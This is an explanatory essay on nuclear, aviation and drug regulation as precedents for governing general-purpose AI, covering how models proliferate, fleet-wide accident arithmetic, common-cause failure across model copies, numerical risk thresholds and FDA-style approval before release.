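# Nuclear, aviation and drug regulation as precedents for containing hazards that multiply and spread, including AI

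## How hazards proliferate and what the three regimes regulate

A proliferating hazard is one that grows because there are more units of it, more people hold it, or it reproduces itself. Nuclear materials, aircraft and medicines all pose such hazards, and governments have regulated each for more than half a century. Since about 2023, company heads and researchers have proposed borrowing from those regimes to govern general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many kinds of task, useful and harmful, without being built for any particular one. Whether doing so makes sense depends a good deal on how the hazard grows, because a rule that works against one form of growth can be useless against another.

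As airliners and power reactors multiply, they mostly stay with known operators. An airline that buys a hundred more aircraft registers each of them, and the authorities know who operates it. The danger rises because the same airline is operating more flights, any of which can go wrong.

The worry with nuclear weapons is that more states will acquire them. The United States was the only country with the bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have it by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Medicines also reach new holders, on a smaller scale. When an opioid tablet passes from a patient to someone without a prescription, which regulators call diversion, the danger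 grows even though there are no more tablets than before.

Other hazards reproduce themselves. If a live virus escapes from a laboratory, every infected person produces more of it. In the early 1970s, when biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, they feared that a modified microbe might spread and cause cancer in people. Vermeer recounts that many of them stopped their experiments until they understood the risk better. Software can also reproduce, as when a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. Most programs wait for a person to copy them, but a copy costs so little that a popular file can reach millions of computers without any manufacturing.

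### The regulators and their units

National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, license reactors and the companies that run them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has more than 170 member countries by Quartz's count. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that nobody diverts material to weapons. These bodies regulate a quantity of material and the facility that holds it. Inspectors can weigh plutonium or enriched uranium, seal the containers, and return later to check that the amounts still match.

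The basic unit of aviation regulation is the aircraft design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, examines a new model of aircraft and issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. Each new aircraft then needs only a check that it matches the design and is fit to fly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets standards that help countries accept one another's approvals. National agencies also license pilots, airlines and repair shops, but nearly everything else they regulate depends on the design.

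The unit of drug regulation is a molecule in a given dose and form for a stated use. A company tests it in patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the European Medicines Agency reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell it. One approval covers every tablet made to the specification. The United States also regulates who may handle drugs that people are likely to misuse. Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors must first register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

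### How an AI model spreads

The best-known general-purpose AI models are large language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and code, usually starting with the simple task of predicting the next word or part of a word. The resulting models have a surprisingly broad range of abilities. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider it nearly impossible to test for all of them, because a model might be good at so many tasks.

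Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. Aircraft designs and drug formulas must be turned into physical products before anyone can use them, whereas the weights are both the design and the product. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the most advanced models in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to make, and running a finished one cost a tiny fraction of that. Far more people could therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one, though most would have had to rent data-center hardware because the strongest models seldom ran on a home computer.

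The simplest way for a model to spread is for someone to copy its weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A thief can also copy and post a model's weights before the developer has released anything.

Developers of open-weight models permit copying by publishing the weights for anyone to download, as the chipmaker Nvidia did in February 2019 with StyleGAN, a program that generates photorealistic human faces. Fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces turned up later that year. Developers can instead host a model, keeping the weights and giving users access over the internet.

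Fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost, lets someone who holds a model's weights specialize it in ways its developer never tested and pass the altered version on. Many developers also sell fine-tuning to customers of their hosted models, so variants multiply even when the weights stay with the developer.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the same abilities. It does not require the stronger model's weights. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed online.

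Rivals can also build an equivalent from scratch. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. A group of researchers took roughly two years to reproduce and publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

Anderljung and colleagues call this the proliferation problem, writing that frontier models "can proliferate rapidly, making accountability difficult". By frontier models they mean highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety on a large scale. They argue that two other problems compound this one. A developer may release a model without knowing about a dangerous ability, because users keep finding new abilities. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, markedly improved its performance. Users also often find ways around the safeguards that a developer trains into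 a model. If a dangerous ability comes to light only after the weights have spread, criminals and hostile governments may already have it, and no regulator can do much about them. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that oversight has to begin while a model is still in development.

The evidence for the speed of proliferation is weaker than the evidence for its routes. It consists largely of the five cases above, which the paper describes as not necessarily typical and in some instances benign. Also, neither StyleGAN nor AlphaFold 2 is a general-purpose model. Several of the paper's many authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in hosted models. Still, the paper calls open release an important public good in general, and recommends restraint only with the most capable models, until developers can show that releasing them is safe.

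### Who compares AI with these industries

People choose different precedents because they have different dangers in mind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has mostly been concerned with very powerful future systems and with rivalry between the countries that build them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with two colleagues, therefore calls for "something like an IAEA". By July 2026, Altman was also citing aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

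Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, sees AI as a product that companies are selling before anyone independent has tested it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he asked for a safety review like the FDA's before AI is widely deployed, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares today's AI systems to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He therefore uses the FAA as his main model. But he thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need harsher rules.

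Vermeer's study for the research organization RAND examines which features of a technology made past governance work or fail, and rates four technologies on those features. Aviation and medicines are not among the four.

| Technology | Threatens safety or security | Has civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Has physical parts that someone can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
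| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The ratings for genetic engineering describe the mid-1970s, when biologists met to agree on rules for their research. Vermeer suggests that parts of the nuclear regime may suit AI if dangerous AI stays expensive and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. If AI turns out to pose little risk, private bodies could set standards by consensus, as they do for the internet. If AI is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering and warns against repeating US encryption policy, which restricted exports of strong encryption products for about two decades. Determined users obtained them anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software firms lost market share.

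The last column of the table matters most. Model weights and code are digital, and Vermeer doubts that nuclear regulation can serve as much of a model for AI unless governments find something physical to control instead. In 2024 Vermeer also found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones. Two years later Amodei was pointing to an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as proof that AI posed real risks to banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The gap has narrowed, though nuclear war remains a much better-specified danger.

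*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation. The review's central finding is that many of these works do not need the two technologies to be alike, because they are not trying to apply a nuclear policy to AI.

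Some writers on AI borrow concepts from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals' ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure deters any of them from racing for dominance. Others draw warnings from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead, which suggests how a rival might receive a similar offer on AI. Still others argue that if serious people once proposed that nations give up control of atomic energy, an international monopoly over computing power can at least be discussed.

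That is a fair account of what the literature does, but the sample is selective. Hatz included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. This sample will lean toward people who find the comparison useful. Hatz cites and answers sceptics, but we cannot tell from the 43 works whether thinking in nuclear terms leads to better policy.

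AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the nuclear comparison inflates hopes of stopping the spread of models and takes effort away from more practical rules. It bases this on three differences. AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI also has no ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium and enriched uranium; advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large quantities of them to China. Finally, even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

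Hatz could accept all three differences and keep the central finding, since a warning or a concept can still apply despite them. The remaining disagreement is about the harm of using the analogy. Hatz reasons that scholars should examine it because policymakers already use it, but the commentary argues that any use of it steers policymakers toward the wrong institutions.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay. Critics often assume that this line was clear from the start, and that AI differs in lacking one. Röhrlich adds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when more foolproof ones existed. Several founders of the nuclear order doubted that they could stop the spread of weapons at all.

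The commentary still recommends drawing on the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as precedents for AI governance. It classes both among bodies that manage capabilities already widely available to states and individuals.

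## Safety targets when the number of units grows

When regulators approve a reactor or aircraft design, they judge how often one unit is likely to fail, but the total number of accidents also depends on how many units are operating. A design that was safe enough for a small fleet can therefore cause an intolerable number of accidents in a large one, even though no single unit has become more dangerous. Nuclear and aviation engineers have responded by setting numerical targets for failure rates and trying to tighten them as fleets grow.

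### The arithmetic

Suppose that N units each run for T years, and that each has the same small chance λ of an accident per year. The expected number of accidents is

N × T × λ

A hundred reactors that run for ten years, each with a yearly accident chance of 1 in 10,000, should have 0.1 accidents between them.

The chance of at least one accident takes another step. Divide the ten years into very short intervals of length dt. In each interval a unit has a chance λdt of an accident, and so a chance 1 − λdt of avoiding one. If accidents are independent of each other, we can multiply the chances of avoiding one across every unit and every interval. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−N × T × λ), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one accident is whatever remains:

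1 − exp(−N × T × λ)

For the hundred reactors this gives 9.5%, almost the same as the expected number of 0.1. The gap between the two figures grows as accidents become more likely. When the expected number is 1, the chance of at least one accident is 63%, because some fleets would have two or three accidents and others none.

If the number of units grows by a fraction g each year, the yearly number of accidents stays level only if λ, the accident rate per unit, falls by a fraction g/(1 + g) each year. When growth is slow, this is close to g, so if a fleet grows by 5% a year, λ must fall by 4.8% a year. If a fleet grows tenfold in a year, λ must fall by 90% in that year.

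The number of accidents may not need to stay constant as the number of units grows. A passenger's risk on any one flight depends only on the accident rate, and if that rate is unchanged, twice as many flights bring twice the benefit and twice the crashes. But each additional reactor adds to the risk for people who live nearby and did not choose it. The engineers who did these calculations also worried that the public would react to the number of accidents and ignore the rate.

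### Reactors

For power reactors, engineers count cases of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and usually at least partly melts. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, which an expert advisory group revised in 1999, sets a target for existing plants of less than about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years (years of operation added up over all reactors). The goal for future plants is no more than one per 100,000 reactor-years.

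The IAEA (2026) listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026. If each of them only just met the target for existing plants, core damage would occur somewhere in the world about once every 24 years on average. With 1,000 such reactors, it would occur about once a decade.

MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) considers a tripling of world nuclear capacity by 2050, which would involve about 40,000 reactor-years between 2005 and 2055. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents would be four. The study says the number should be one or less, since more would threaten public health and destroy confidence in the industry. It recommends a tenfold improvement, to one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, which the designers of new plants said they had already achieved. Even at that rate, the expected number is 0.4, which leaves a one-in-three chance of at least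 one accident over the fifty years.

The expansion has not happened so far. The world had just over 400 reactors in 2003 and has about as many now, so the industry has not had to show that it can cut the accident rate as fast as the fleet grows.

Real reactors may not meet these targets. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima in Japan, and one each at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in Ukraine and Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a lower rate of core melts, one per 3,704 reactor-years, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear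 reactors?* also gives a rate of about one per 1,900 reactor-years, but bases it on ten events, with Fukushima counted once.

These estimates depend on how much damage counts as an accident, which reactors are included, and whether Fukushima is counted as one accident or three. The IAEA publishes no list of accidents that would settle these questions. But all the estimates are well above the target for existing plants. The table shows what the rates would mean if they stayed constant.

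| Core damage per reactor-year | 417 reactors: one accident every | 417 reactors: chance within 10 years | 1,000 reactors: one accident every | 1,000 reactors: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,900 (higher estimate from the record) | 4.6 years | 89% | 1.9 years | over 99% |
| 1 in 3,704 (lower estimate from the record) | 8.9 years | 68% | 3.7 years | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 (target for existing plants) | 24 years | 34% | 10 years | 63% |
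| 1 in 100,000 (goal for future plants) | 240 years | 4% | 100 years | 10% |

The first two rows may overstate the risk from today's reactors. The IAEA counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation worldwide by January 2026, about 5,300 more than Raju's count, and no commercial reactor had suffered a meltdown since Fukushima. If the rate were still one meltdown per 1,900 reactor-years, the chance of going 5,300 reactor-years without one would be only 6%. At one per 10,000, it would be 59%. This is some evidence of improvement, but the record is too short to show that existing plants meet their target.

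A single accident is also weak evidence about the true accident rate. MIT counted one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in 2,679 American reactor-years up to 2002. That observed rate is nearly four times the 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year that experts had calculated for American plants. But a fleet with exactly the calculated rate would have had almost a one-in-four chance of at least one accident by then.

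Engineers calculate such rates by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways parts of a plant could fail, follow each sequence of failures to see whether it ends in core damage, and combine the probabilities. The results for new designs can be extremely low. The French company Areva calculated about seven cases of core damage per 10 million reactor-years for its European Pressurised Reactor, and Westinghouse about five for its AP1000. Indian officials gave a figure of one for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

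Raju used the accident record to estimate the probability that the true rate for reactors in general was as low as that last figure. Starting with no preference for any rate, and using the same model of independent accidents as above, he got about four in a trillion trillion. The conclusion held when he assumed that safety standards had improved exponentially. The accidents all happened in older designs, so a particular new design could still be much safer, but they give a strong reason to distrust the method that produced the figures.

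Much of the trouble comes from multiplying probabilities. In 1966 General Electric reasoned that each of a reactor's three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together once in a million. That is right only if the failures are independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance that 12 would fail together was about 1 in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several units fail together because they share a flaw. At Fukushima the flaw was a site that the sea could flood.

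Accident counts also leave out severity. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, moderate and large nuclear events became less common after Three Mile Island, but Fukushima caused more damage than all the other events combined. With such a record, the average damage per accident does not stabilize, because the next accident may exceed the total from all earlier ones. A fleet could therefore meet a target for the number of accidents and still do more harm than a fleet that missed it.

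### Airliners

Air traffic was growing in the early 1990s, and the industry feared that accidents would increase with it. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992) reported that airlines had been losing about 1.5 large jets per million flights for 15 years. Weener, a chief engineer at Boeing, expected five more accidents a year by 2005 even if the rate kept falling slowly. In *Welcome Address*, Matthews (1992), chairman of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent industry body, warned that traffic would double within ten years. At a constant accident rate, this would mean some 25 major accidents a year, and he thought politicians would respond with hasty rules.

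Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later made its own projection in its *Global Fatal Accident Review 1980-1996* (1998). The review found that, excluding the former Soviet countries and their aircraft, the yearly number of fatal accidents had risen by 32% over the period, mainly because traffic had grown. If the number kept rising at that rate, it would reach 44 a year by 2010, or one every eight days. But the CAA pointed out that the number had been falling since 1990.

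FlightGlobal reported that the 1990s had more fatal accidents than the 1980s, although the risk per flight was slightly lower. Safety campaigns ran throughout the decade, but many relied on training and changing attitudes, which took years to have an effect.

In the United States, the fatal aviation accident rate had stopped falling by the early 1990s, and the industry expected flying to double in 15 to 20 years, according to the trade magazine ISHN. In 1998 the Clinton administration set a goal of cutting the rate by 80% by 2007. The FAA was projecting 37% more commercial aviation between 1999 and 2007. With that growth, a 27% cut in the rate would have kept the number of fatal accidents level, and an 80% cut would have reduced it by nearly three quarters.

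The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, was responsible for meeting the goal for airlines. Its analysts sorted past accidents by type, such as flying into the ground or losing control of the aircraft, and traced the events that led to them. They scored possible remedies by how much risk each would remove and how practical it was. Members then adopted several dozen of the best, largely voluntarily. These were mostly changes to training, procedures and cockpit equipment.

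Much of the available improvement in aviation safety lay in fitting known devices to more aircraft. American airlines used to lose several aircraft a year in collisions with terrain. In 1975 the FAA ordered them to install a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and Weener recounts that such accidents dropped to zero for years. The device spread slowly elsewhere. The CAA found that nearly 40% of the fatal accidents between 1980 and 1996 involved aircraft without safety equipment that was already on the market.

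*Improving Air Safety* (2001), written by economists who study air safety and published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized the American programme for looking too much at past accidents and too little at the new dangers that growth would bring, such as crowded runways. The programme also concentrated on the last moment at which someone could have prevented a crash, which usually put the pilot at fault. This choice greatly affects the share of accidents blamed on pilots. Investigators had blamed flight crews for 70% or more of accidents worldwide. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) instead classified accidents by what started the chain of events, and attributed 27% of fatal accidents on US airlines between 1990 and 2011 to pilot error and 31% to equipment failure.

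The programme appears to have met its goal. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the team. Engines, weather forecasts and navigation were improving anyway, and Oster and colleagues found that the yearly number of fatal accidents outside the United States also fell between 1995 and 2003.

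Fatal accidents never became as frequent as the feared one every week or two. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven in about 40 million flights worldwide. It does not count quite the same flights as the CAA did, but seven is far fewer than 44. US airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, until an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

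Aviation shows that an industry can cut its failure rate faster than its fleet grows. Slow growth made this easier, since traffic that doubles in 10 to 20 years grows by only 3.5% to 7% a year. Accidents were also frequent enough to study and rarely destroyed more than one aircraft, so the industry could learn from each before it had many more aircraft in the air.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

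Aircraft designers work to a stricter limit than any of these. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces this limit to a 1988 FAA document.

Regulators derived the limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls. New designs were to do no worse, so they were allowed at most one such accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, an admittedly arbitrary number. Dividing the allowance equally gives each failure a limit of one per billion flight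 hours.

The limit is very low even for a whole industry. By Weener's count, large commercial jets had flown about 361 million hours in total up to 1992. A failure that occurred at exactly the limiting rate would have had only a 30% chance of happening at least once in that time.

For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers can work toward such figures by testing each part and adding backups, provided the backups are independent. This is harder with software. Suppose a team runs a program for T hours without a failure. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of this result is exp(−λ × T). To bring that chance below 5% for a rate of one failure per billion hours, the team needs about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

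Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at NASA, concluded in 1993 that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software to the level that aviation requires. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, with the aircraft's computers voting on the result. The combined reliability can be calculated from the failure rates of the individual versions only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

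Aviation authorities certify that software developers followed a demanding process, set out in an industry standard called DO-178, rather than asking for a failure rate. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more the developer has to do. For the most critical software, developers link every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and test each condition that can affect a decision in the program. People other than the programmers verify much of the work. Following the process does not show how often the software will fail, and it helps little when the requirements themselves are wrong, as they were for the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

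A general-purpose AI model fits this process badly. Nobody writes a list of requirements that an inspector could trace to particular weights, and people use the model for tasks its developer never considered. Testing is somewhat more promising than it was for flight software, because a model can answer many test requests at once. About three million requests without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure per million requests. But the claim holds only if the test requests resemble those the model will get in use. A model's users change constantly, and some search for requests that the testers missed.

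### A thousand copies with one flaw

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year.

| | Independent failures | One flaw that fails all copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year with ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
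| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | 1 in 10 to the power 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years with no failure | about 1 in 22,000 | 99% |

The average is the same in both columns, so a target for expected failures would treat the two fleets as equally safe. That may be reasonable if each failure does a fixed amount of harm, but not if failures make each other worse. A hospital can cope with one faulty AI assistant by sending the work to another, but not if every assistant in the country fails on the same morning.

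The last row shows how much regulators can learn from experience. When copies fail independently, a fleet with this failure rate will soon have a failure, so ten years without one would be strong evidence that the rate is lower. When the risk comes from a flaw that all copies would share, ten years without a failure are likely whether or not the flaw exists. Adding copies does not help, because each new copy repeats the same test. The yearly chance of a failure stays at 1 in 1,000, and the eventual failure is larger.

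Real copies fall somewhere between the two columns, because they work on different requests and a flaw may appear only with certain kinds of request. Nuclear analysts often handle such cases by assuming that a certain share of failures have a common cause. If that share were only 10%, the chance that all 1,000 copies fail together would be 1 in 10,000 a year. Most failures in the day-to-day record would still be independent, so an analyst relying on that record alone could easily miss the larger danger.

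The same reasoning applies when developers use one AI model to check another. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks, it may overlook the same mistakes, much as a single tsunami disabled most of Fukushima's backup generators. A model from another developer should be a better check, but developers need to measure how much better. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately still failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

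One advantage of a shared flaw is that a developer who finds it can correct every copy they control with a single change.

### Numerical limits on AI risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could express a threshold as an estimate of risk, as reactor and aircraft regulators do, or in other terms. Companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

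Koessler and colleagues argue for stating the risk itself. A developer or regulator would decide in advance how likely and how severe a harm it would accept. For example, it might require that a new system raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Unlike a capability threshold, a numerical limit shows how much harm the people who set it are willing to accept, and it is harder to adjust once a company has a finished model that it wants to sell. Developers also remain free to choose which safeguards to use to reduce the risk.

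They do not think such estimates are good enough yet to decide whether a company may release a model. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds for decisions. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use numerical risk targets to determine which safety measures are adequate.

The main difficulty is the lack of base rates. Raju had eight damaged reactors to count, and even that record was open to dispute. There is no comparable record for the catastrophes that worry AI researchers, and one model's good record is weak evidence about its successor, which may have new abilities. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range, when a regulator needs a specific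 threshold. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and measuring how much a model adds to the risk that exists without it. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for certainty.

A margin helps only if the estimate is roughly right. Reactor manufacturers had decades of data on pumps, valves and generators, and still calculated accident rates hundreds of times lower than the observed rates. AI developers have less data and a similar incentive to produce reassuring estimates. Koessler and colleagues themselves list the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds.

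Because of the fleet arithmetic, a limit for AI has to cover a model's total use, and someone has to revisit it as use grows. A model that fails once in a billion requests would fail about once a day if it answered a billion requests a day. The developer of a hosted model can count requests and could stop adding users. For an open-weight model, nobody knows how many copies are running or for how long, so two of the three numbers in the formula are missing. Growth can also be far too fast for the aviation remedy. If the number of copies rises tenfold in a few months, engineers have only those months to find and remove nine tenths of the failures.

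Deliberate misuse fits the formula even worse, because an attacker, unlike metal fatigue, looks for the weakest safeguard and may tell others about it. A published way around a model's safeguards is likely to work on every copy that has them, so the attempts are far from independent. The older industries have never agreed on how to count deliberate attacks. The CAA left terrorism and sabotage out of its accident figures. Oster and colleagues included them, because a passenger faces the risk either way, and attributed 15% of fatal events on US airlines between 1990 and 2011 to terrorism, conflict or crime. MIT treated attacks on reactors separately from accidents and gave no probability for them, because the danger depended on the threat, the site and the government's own security.

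For misuse, it makes more sense to limit how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success, as Koessler and colleagues do in their cyberattack example. Testers can get some evidence of this by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. To estimate the expected number of attacks, a regulator would still have to multiply the result by the number of people who want to do harm and can get the model. That number is always uncertain, and it can rise sharply as soon as the model's weights become public.

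## Approval before release

A dangerous drug is much easier to deal with before it goes on sale than after millions of people have it at home, so drug regulators do much of their work in advance. Many people want governments to regulate AI the same way, and "an FDA for AI" has been a popular slogan since 2023. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) criticize most such proposals for relying on vague metaphors and try to describe precisely what the FDA does.

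Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell call it, combines two powers. The regulator can make a company test its product, and can forbid the company to sell it if the results are poor. Governments often use the first power alone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, made some developers report test results but gave nobody the power to block a release because of them. A company that needs approval has a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to run the tests the way the regulator wants. Drug companies also have to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they earn most from their newest products and will soon need approval for another.

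### How the FDA approves a drug

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA, which has 30 days to object. From then on the agency knows who is running the trials and can halt them. Trials normally have three phases, for which the FDA gives these rough figures:

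| Phase | Participants | What the company wants to know | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Which doses are safe? | 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? | 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | How well does it work, and how often does it do harm? | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. After Phase III, the company sends the FDA a dossier with the trial data, animal studies, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists go through the data themselves, and inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. For a new molecule, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the dossier, or six if the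 drug could be a major advance. It weighs benefits against harms, so it will accept much worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a sleeping pill.

Even large trials miss rare side effects. If a reaction strikes one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 participants will have it. Companies therefore have to keep reporting serious reactions after approval, and the FDA can change the label, require more studies or take the drug off the market.

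Companies often neglect the follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 such studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%) and submitted results for another 8. A company has much less reason to hurry once it has approval, so it would be unwise to approve an AI model because its developer promises to test it later.

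### The disasters behind the law

Under a 1906 law, the US government could act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs only once they were on sale. In 1937 a company called Massengill dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required drugs to be safe. The government could seize this one only because the company had called it an "elixir", a term for medicines containing alcohol, and it contained none. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days.

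Thalidomide tested the 1938 law. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children worldwide had severe birth defects as a result. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time, until reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe. But the law exempted experimental drugs, and the company seeking approval had meanwhile given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called research. At least 17 American children had birth defects from the drug.

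In 1962 Congress put drug trials under the FDA's supervision and required researchers to get participants' consent. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not object in time, and required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug works. This last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous regardless of whether it worked. Congress had been debating a drug bill for some time, and the thalidomide scandal won it enough support to pass.

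### What caution costs

Drug trials are slow and expensive. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that each approved drug costs $2.6 billion, including failed drugs and the cost of capital. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public data to estimate a median of about $1 billion. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the burden comes from the required experiments and relatively little from the regulator's decision.

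Patients are also harmed when a useful drug arrives late or never. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He attributed most of the fall to the 1962 law, and found little evidence that the drugs it kept out were mostly useless. But the decline began before the law, and Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug research had also become much less productive in Britain, though the fall there was smaller.

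The benefits of the 1962 law are easier to see in the drugs that were already on sale. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products that companies had introduced since 1938 without having to prove they worked. By 1984 it had classed 1,051 as ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had presumably taken them instead of something better.

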